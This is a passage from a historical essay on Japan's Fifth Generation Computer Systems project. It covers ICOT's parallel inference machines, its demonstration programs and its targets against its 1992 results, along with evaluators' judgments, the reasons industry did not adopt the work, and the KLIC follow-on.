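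That total is a peak figure, roughly what 512 processors would achieve if none ever waited for work or data. The test program was append, which does very little except join lists. ICOT equated the 250 million reductions with 3.6 billion ordinary instructions, or about 14 per reduction, whereas the 1981 committee had allowed 100 to 1,000 per inference. PIM's specialised instructions, which did more work at a time, may explain some of the difference, but a step of append is also a very small inference.

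All the models ran the same operating system, PIMOS, which ICOT wrote entirely in KL1. A single central manager would have slowed down hundreds of processors, so PIMOS divided the management work among a hierarchy of managers. It also had tools for finding errors and for showing how busy each processor was. By 1992, programmers had used it for more than four years, first on the Multi-PSI and then on PIM. In its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, ICOT said that PIMOS could in principle manage up to a million processors, but no PIM had more than 512.

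Dividing the work among processors remained difficult. At a Japanese conference in 1993, Hiroyoshi Hatazawa and Susumu Arai of Fujitsu and ICOT reported on an automatic method for PIM/p that assigned tasks to processors at random. It was not very efficient, because tasks often ended up far from their data and the connections between processors filled with traffic. Good results usually required a programmer who understood both the problem and the machine.

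### The demonstration programs

ICOT showed more than twenty programs at the June 1992 conference, which almost 2,000 people attended. It reported that parallel processing had made its applications several dozen to hundreds of times faster than on a single ICOT processor. These speedups measure how well the programs used parallelism, not how their speed compared with that of an ordinary workstation.

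The Model Generation Theorem Prover (MGTP) had some of the best results. Roughly, it assumes that a theorem is false and tries to construct a consistent situation in which it is false. When several possibilities are open, it treats each as a separate case. If every case ends in a contradiction, the theorem is true. This method suits a parallel machine very well because different processors can work on different cases with little communication. MGTP also restored some of the search that KL1 lacked, but the researchers had to program that search themselves.

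The theorem prover MGTP ran more than 200 times faster on a PIM/m with 256 processors than on a single processor, according to Hasegawa (1994), whose group at ICOT developed it. Mark Stickel, an American specialist who worked with the group, confirmed in *Automated Theorem-Proving Research In The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (1993) that MGTP had also proved previously open results in finite algebra.

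The speed-up took several years. *Report on ICOT*, by a visiting researcher, describes how the group worked on a set of challenge problems from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. ICOT first solved them with many special tricks, then without the tricks but with very poor speed-up, and finally with speed-up nearly in proportion to the number of processors. On some problems MGTP also needed far fewer intermediate results than Argonne's own prover, OTTER. So part of the success came from a better method, which would have helped on any computer.

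One program lined up the amino acid sequences of several proteins to find the parts they share, which helps biologists predict what a protein does and how it is related to others. Another simulated how a protein folds. ICOT's American partners stated in a grant report published on Grantome that the folding program ran 180 times faster on 256 processors, about 70% of the ideal speed-up. This was a clear success for parallel computing, but simulating protein folding has little to do with drawing conclusions from a knowledge base.

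**Circuit design.** Several programs designed or tested chips by arranging components, routing the wires between them, and simulating the finished circuit. The simulator used a method called Time Warp, in which each processor simulates its own part of the circuit without waiting for the others, and goes back if it receives a signal it should have handled earlier. This is a form of backtracking, which ICOT's programmers had removed from the language, so they wrote it themselves.

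HELIC-II, a legal reasoning system, applied the law to descriptions of criminal cases. One part used MGTP to apply rules from statutes. The other compared the facts with past cases, because a statute seldom settles what a word such as "intent" covers. ICOT considered the system's abilities and speed significant for practical use. It was perhaps the demonstration closest to what the planners had meant by knowledge information processing.

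**Knowledge bases.** Kappa-P was a parallel database whose tables could contain other tables, which suits irregular data such as protein descriptions. Quixote ran on top of it, storing objects, their properties and rules about them, and inferring further facts. ICOT tested the pair on biological databases and described them as the largest systems anyone had built on a parallel computer in a parallel language.

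The project's work on discourse, meaning connected text rather than single sentences, began in the initial stage with a program called DUALS. It used CIL, a language ICOT developed for representing the information a sentence gives about a situation. ICOT's conference record, *第五世代コンピュータ国際会議1992 会議録* (1992), lists several later programs, including one from Toshiba that analysed the structure of Japanese texts and ICOT's Dulcinea, which generated texts that argued for a position. ICOT called the discourse and argument programs experimental, and none of them came close to the spoken dialogue in the 1981 plan.

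Fuchi told the conference that the circuit, genetic and legal programs were nearly large enough for practical use. Kahaner was impressed by the demonstrations but described the applications as small prototypes, and thought ICOT should perhaps have concentrated on a few big ones. Both could be right, because a program can handle a realistic problem without being ready for a company to install and rely on.

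### Was it artificial intelligence?

Gaines wrote that ICOT's activities involved "no direct research on artificial intelligence or human-computer interaction". This is a fair description of where most of the effort went in the first years. He relied on a progress report from 1984, when the PSI and DELTA were the most visible results.

Taken literally, however, the claim about artificial intelligence was already wrong when he made it. By 1985 ICOT was working on DUALS, a system for understanding text, which is one of the oldest problems in the field. Over the whole project, its researchers also studied how to form explanations, learn rules from examples, and withdraw a conclusion when new facts contradict it. McCarthy had helped to found this last subject, non-monotonic reasoning, as a step towards common sense. MGTP and HELIC-II later made the claim even harder to defend. But ICOT mostly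 studied forms of reasoning and did not try to collect common-sense knowledge.

Gaines was closer to the truth about human-computer interaction. When ICOT dropped speech and images, it gave up most of the planned "intelligent interface". The text programs covered part of the rest, but they were studies of language, and nearly all the people who used ICOT's machines were programmers.

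## How far were the goals met, and why did industry not adopt the machines?

ICOT presented its final results at a conference in Tokyo from 1 to 5 June 1992. That week MITI announced that anyone, in Japan or abroad, could have the project's software free. The offer covered more than 70 large programs with their source code, which people could change and copy without restriction.

On 5 June The New York Times reported, under the headline "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation", that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and produced no technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The article contrasted MITI's willingness to give the software away, "even [to] foreigners", with the fear of 1982. In a report for the Office of Naval Research Asian Office, Kahaner wrote that MITI had discussed giving the software away for about a year, and hoped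 to find more users and encourage cooperation with other countries. Kahaner also thought that the software would probably have gone unused outside Japan otherwise.

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces the article with a photograph caption that quotes Fuchi as saying people criticised the project "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". This reads like a confession, but the printed text of his keynote has a very similar sentence in which he describes what critics were "claiming".

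### The end date and the cost

Sources give either 1992 or 1993 as the project's end, because the original ten years ended in March 1992 and the extra year of evaluation ended in March 1993. *Biography Summary*, an account of Furukawa's career, gives 1992. The IPSJ Computer Museum also gives 1992 although it counts eleven years, probably because Japan's 1992 financial year lasted until March 1993.

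Sources disagree less about the cost. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) puts it at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million at 130 yen to the dollar. Furukawa's figures, reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner 1993), come to nearly the same total. The New York Times rounded the sum to $400 million.

### The targets and the results

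| 1981 target | Best result by 1992 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inference at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 150 to 250 million, depending on the machine and the measurement | Met, at the lower end |
| A prototype with about 1,000 processors | 1,056 processors spread over five machines, with 512 in the largest | Partly met |
| Knowledge base of 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, with retrieval within several seconds | Working database software, tested on biological data; no known figures for capacity or retrieval time | Partly met at most |
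| Translation with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy | None | Not attempted |
| Question answering with 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in a variety of professional fields | Separate systems for criminal law, circuit design and fault diagnosis; no known totals for words or rules | Partly met at most |
| Typewriter that takes dictation, with 10,000 words | None | Not attempted |
| Spoken dialogue with 10,000 words and "natural conversation" | Experimental programs for written Japanese | Speech not attempted; conversation missed |
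| Recognising a few hundred speakers | None | Not attempted |
| Storing about 100,000 pictures | None | Not attempted |
| Go at grade 1 | No program near that level | Missed |

Inference speed is the only ability for which the evidence shows that ICOT reached the committee's number, and even there the sources differ. Bibel wrote on 4 June 1992 that parallel processing had enabled the project to meet its target of 100 million LIPS. Kahaner, who attended the same conference, thought the latest machine was only "on the verge" of it and wondered whether a real application could sustain such a speed. Ueda (2018), in *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages"), gives 200 million for the PIM/m, while ICOT's own estimate for a full PIM/p was 250 million. Edward Feigenbaum, whose book had done so much to spread the alarm, reported 150 million with Shrobe in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993).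 All these figures count a very small step as an inference.

ICOT's own conference programme is the best evidence of which abilities it did not attempt. *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* lists twenty applications and software tools. Three handled Japanese text, but none handled speech, pictures or translation, and none played Go.

Dulcinea, one of the three text programs, shows how far ICOT was from natural conversation. A user chose a subject, such as traffic, and a conclusion for the program to defend. In an example from *Domains and Themes of Arguments*, Dulcinea argued for a two-way lane on the grounds that bus services might otherwise lose passengers and stop. It then answered the concern about danger to pedestrians by noting that buses in London had turned their headlights on. The argument was respectably planned, but the program could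 only use facts, rules and judgments that someone had already given it. ICOT's own description, *What Is Argument Text Generation*, says that computers had difficulty producing coherent texts.

The 1981 committee blamed slow computers more than anything else for the lack of progress in artificial intelligence. ICOT built much faster machines for inference but never tried them on translation or speech, so it did not test that belief on two of the hardest problems. Systems that learn from very large collections of text and recorded speech have since reached the translation and dictation targets. They needed enormous computing power, as the committee had expected, but they use it for arithmetic rather than logical inference.

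### What the foreign evaluators thought

On 3 June 1992, during the conference, ICOT held a closed workshop to collect opinions on the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists ten foreign speakers with ten minutes each, followed by a MITI presentation about the free software. ICOT had invited foreign researchers who had collaborated with it, according to Uchida and Fuchi's *Preface* (1992).

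Shapiro (1992) joked that the workshop seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room. Members of the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged MITI to keep ICOT open. He added that the speakers had not coordinated their remarks as far as he knew, so perhaps their opinions were sensible after all. Shapiro belonged to the same group and also asked for ICOT to continue.

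Shapiro thought that ICOT had reached its technological goals and that its applications showed that logic programming was practical. He and others had hoped the project would prove beyond doubt that logic programming was superior, with commercial applications well on the way, but this had not happened.

Bibel called the project "an outstanding success". He had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979 and admitted that readers might consider him biased, but asked what was wrong with that in science. He felt that ICOT had achieved all its "core" targets, but refused to use the 1981 report as a checklist, calling that an accountant's method and rather meaningless for basic research. He conceded that an economist would have to judge the project a total failure so far, because its economic impact was "probably close to zero".

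Bibel also believed ICOT had proved that logic speeds up the production of software "by orders of magnitude". Its programmers did work fast, writing a large body of parallel software in about two and a half years, including some 133,000 lines of the operating system PIMOS. But Bibel did not compare them with a team writing the same programs in a conventional language, so his evidence supports only the much weaker claim that a logic language did not prevent good programmers from producing a lot of code.

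In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (1992), Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory answered a series of questions about the project. He concluded that a complete, useful computing system could be built on logic programming, but that the result was not so much easier to use that people would switch at once. He also concluded that special hardware did not make knowledge-based systems faster than they would be on general-purpose hardware. To the question of whether the project had made Japan newly visible in computer science, he answered "absolutely yes".

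Evan Tick, an American who had spent a year at ICOT on a visitors' grant, thought that most foreign evaluators had overlooked its effect on people. He describes engineers from rival companies working together, using electronic mail and publishing abroad, all of which was unusual in Japanese industry in the early 1980s (Tick 1992, in *ICOT Evaluation Report*). An unusually large number of them earned doctorates. Several left the companies that had sent them, which Tick thought had surprised some employers.

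### Why the machines stayed in the laboratory

Japan's computer makers had built the hardware and supplied most of the staff, so they understood the technology better than any other possible customer. Kahaner and other visitors repeatedly asked people in the industry how much the project had affected it, and the answer was consistently a polite "not much".

**Ordinary processors got faster.** In 1993 ICOT released KLIC, a version of its language KL1 for ordinary computers. It ran at 3.7 million LIPS on a workstation with DEC's Alpha processor, according to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994). A processor in ICOT's PIM had managed between 300,000 and 600,000 reductions per second, the nearest equivalent measure. By that count, fewer than seventy Alpha processors would have matched the peak speed of a PIM/p with 512 processors. The comparison is rough, since the test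 programs may have differed and peak speeds ignore the time processors spend waiting for each other, but these problems probably don't account for a speed difference of six times or more per processor.

Tick pointed out that Japanese companies had no experience designing microprocessors in 1982, and that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog a technology that improved every year. Bibel accepted that general-purpose machines might overtake a special one before its makers had finished it, but he still expected special machines to win eventually. These points account well for the failure of the hardware, but they cannot explain why companies did not want the software either.

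ICOT had written its major software in KL1, and Uchida acknowledged that it ran only on the inference machines. A small KL1 system for Unix, then the usual workstation operating system, was good enough for learning the language but could not run the large programs. So when MITI offered the software to the world in June 1992, hardly anybody outside the project had a computer that could run the most interesting parts of it.

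Incompatibility was a serious obstacle, and KLIC later removed much of it. Universities used KLIC for teaching and research, but no manufacturer built a business on it. Incompatibility therefore cannot have been the main reason industry did not adopt the machines, although by 1993 it was perhaps too late to find out what an earlier release would have done.

**The applications had no customers.** Shapiro thought that ICOT had developed its applications in an "artificial setup", and that the people who needed a program should write it where they needed it. He proposed about fifty research grants of ¥10 million a year each, so that groups around the world could write their own applications. The total, ¥500 million a year, was about 7% of ICOT's 1991 budget.

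Feigenbaum and Shrobe also put much of the blame on the lack of practical applications. ICOT had produced demonstrations but had not put any program into regular use, and the manufacturers became disenchanted without a stream of programs that customers found effective. MITI's own assessment committee rated the results highly as research but did not think companies could sell them within a few years. Bibel defended the late arrival of applications by arguing that nobody could have written them before the machines and basic software existed. But this does not explain why ICOT's researchers chose the problems themselves. A hospital or an insurance company could have described its needs in 1985, and might have told ICOT that it did not need parallel inference.

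**KL1 lacked Prolog's built-in search.** It could not automatically go back and try another answer, so a company with a Prolog program would have had to rewrite much of it for the PIM. Ueda's retrospective explains why the designers accepted this limitation. In 1983 Shapiro told them that their list of requirements had "too many good features", so they began to look for the smallest set that would work. Ueda's GHC was simple enough for the hardware group to welcome it too, and he considers that simplicity the key to their agreement.

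Bibel conceded that KL1 was not a purely logical language but thought it the best compromise available. KL1 dropped Prolog's search, which may explain why many Prolog programmers abroad showed little interest. This explains much less about industry's response, because Prolog had search and ran on ordinary workstations but still remained a minority language. Feigenbaum and Shrobe blamed ICOT's reliance on a language "outside the mainstream", an objection that applies equally to Prolog.

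**The market had changed.** According to the New York Times, ICOT's direction had seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the industry's by 1992. Companies were replacing large central computers with networks of workstations and personal computers, and they wanted software that worked with what they already had. Stevens concluded that joint government-industry projects may be unable to "read the market" over a long period and should probably be short.

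Fuchi cited the same change in ICOT's defence. He said that Unix, the programming language C and the simplified processors used in workstations had all started as research, and that such technologies often took ten or twenty years to reach businesses. His point about how long research can take is fair, but it does not show that businesses would eventually adopt parallel inference too.

The lack of applications seems the most important of these explanations. Customers put up with odd languages and special hardware when a program does something valuable that they cannot get elsewhere, and ICOT never had such a program. Demand for artificial intelligence was also weaker than the planners had expected. In 1993, Yamadori of JIPDEC wrote that many Japanese companies had tried expert systems, but that people doubted whether artificial intelligence could spread further without established methods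 for developing it.

Few of the people who published evaluations could have described the customers' view. In March 1993 *Communications of the ACM* printed personal perspectives by four leading ICOT researchers (Fuchi, Furukawa, Ueda and Chikayama) and three others who had worked on logic programming (Tick, Kowalski and Ken Kahn, an American specialist in concurrent logic languages).

### Was it only basic research?

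Fuchi said in 1984 that the project aimed at basic technology, not short-term benefit. *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (Fuchi, 1987) also presented the project as a source of basic technologies for future systems, including translation systems. So he did not invent this defence in 1992 to answer bad reviews.

It also fits part of the 1981 plan, including Okamatsu's case for public money and the committee's view that an early failure could be as valuable as a success. By that standard, Stevens's negative answer on special hardware is a useful but expensive result.

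The defence does not fit the table of abilities well. A requirement that a translation system cost at most 30% as much as human translators is a product specification, and the committee expected wide use of its computers in the 1990s. Stevens himself could not tell whether Japan had wanted product prototypes. He thought people had confused basic research with advanced development and then judged the project by the wrong criteria. The 1981 text caused much of that confusion because it set targets of both kinds without separating them.

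Fuchi told the 1992 conference that the technology needed about five more years to mature. No commercial successor to the PIM appeared in that time.

The project has a better claim to have advanced concurrent programming, where many processes run at once. Ueda, who designed GHC and so is not a neutral source, traces several later lines of work to it and its relatives. One is concurrent constraint programming, in which processes communicate by adding and checking pieces of partial information. He also quotes a letter in which Ian Foster of Argonne called Swift, his group's language for large parallel computations, concurrent logic programming "in another guise". The letter shows that the ideas reached people with no stake in ICOT's reputation, though most users of such languages have probably never heard of the project.

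The project's effect on careers is easier to measure. Uchida reported that about 30 researchers moved from ICOT or its partner companies to major universities between the 1991 and 1993 financial years. Tick wondered whether Japan needed a national project of this size to create such networks of researchers, or whether the networks would now renew themselves. He would have preferred a permanent institute of computer science, free of the pressure to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

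Ueda gave his retrospective at a Japanese software conference. The organiser who invited him, born in 1981, had thought of the project as a piece of history that ended in great failure, until an earlier talk by Ueda changed his mind. Ueda thinks even 25 years is too short to judge the project's concepts. That may be a fair standard for an idea about programming, but it sets no date by which anyone could call the project a failure.

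### KLIC and the follow-on project

MITI announced at the June 1992 conference that it would pay for more work after the main project. The follow-on project ran from April 1993 to March 1995 at ¥1.3 billion a year, less than a fifth of ICOT's budget for 1991. By the time it began, ICOT's own staff had fallen from 90 in the 1991 financial year to 40, and the number of people working on contract from 500 to 50. Both numbers then stayed the same until the project ended.

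The main task was to make KL1 run without the special machines. KLIC does this by translating a KL1 program into C, which nearly every computer can run. A library of C routines does jobs that PIMOS had done, such as finding errors and managing parallel work. A simple program can leave out most of the library and run on a small personal computer. ICOT released the version for single processors in November 1993. The parallel version followed in September 1994 and used existing software to pass messages between processors, so it could run on machines from many manufacturers.

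ICOT's researchers then moved some of their larger programs to KLIC. They shrank the theorem prover, the legal system and the knowledge representation language Quixote because commercial parallel computers had fewer processors and less memory than the PIMs. By late 1994, people at about 2,200 sites in 45 countries had copied 12,000 files from ICOT's server, 40% of them to Japan and 30% to the United States. These downloads are better evidence of interest than of use, but Uchida also reported that dozens of universities taught with KLIC.

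ICOT's research centre closed in March 1995. Several universities took the PIMs, and the PIM/p and PIM/m later went to the National Science Museum in Tokyo. Ueda's laboratory at Waseda University maintained KLIC until the early 2000s, and in 2016 Ueda got it running again on modern processors. A single core then ran KL1 programs ten times faster than ten processors together had twenty years earlier.
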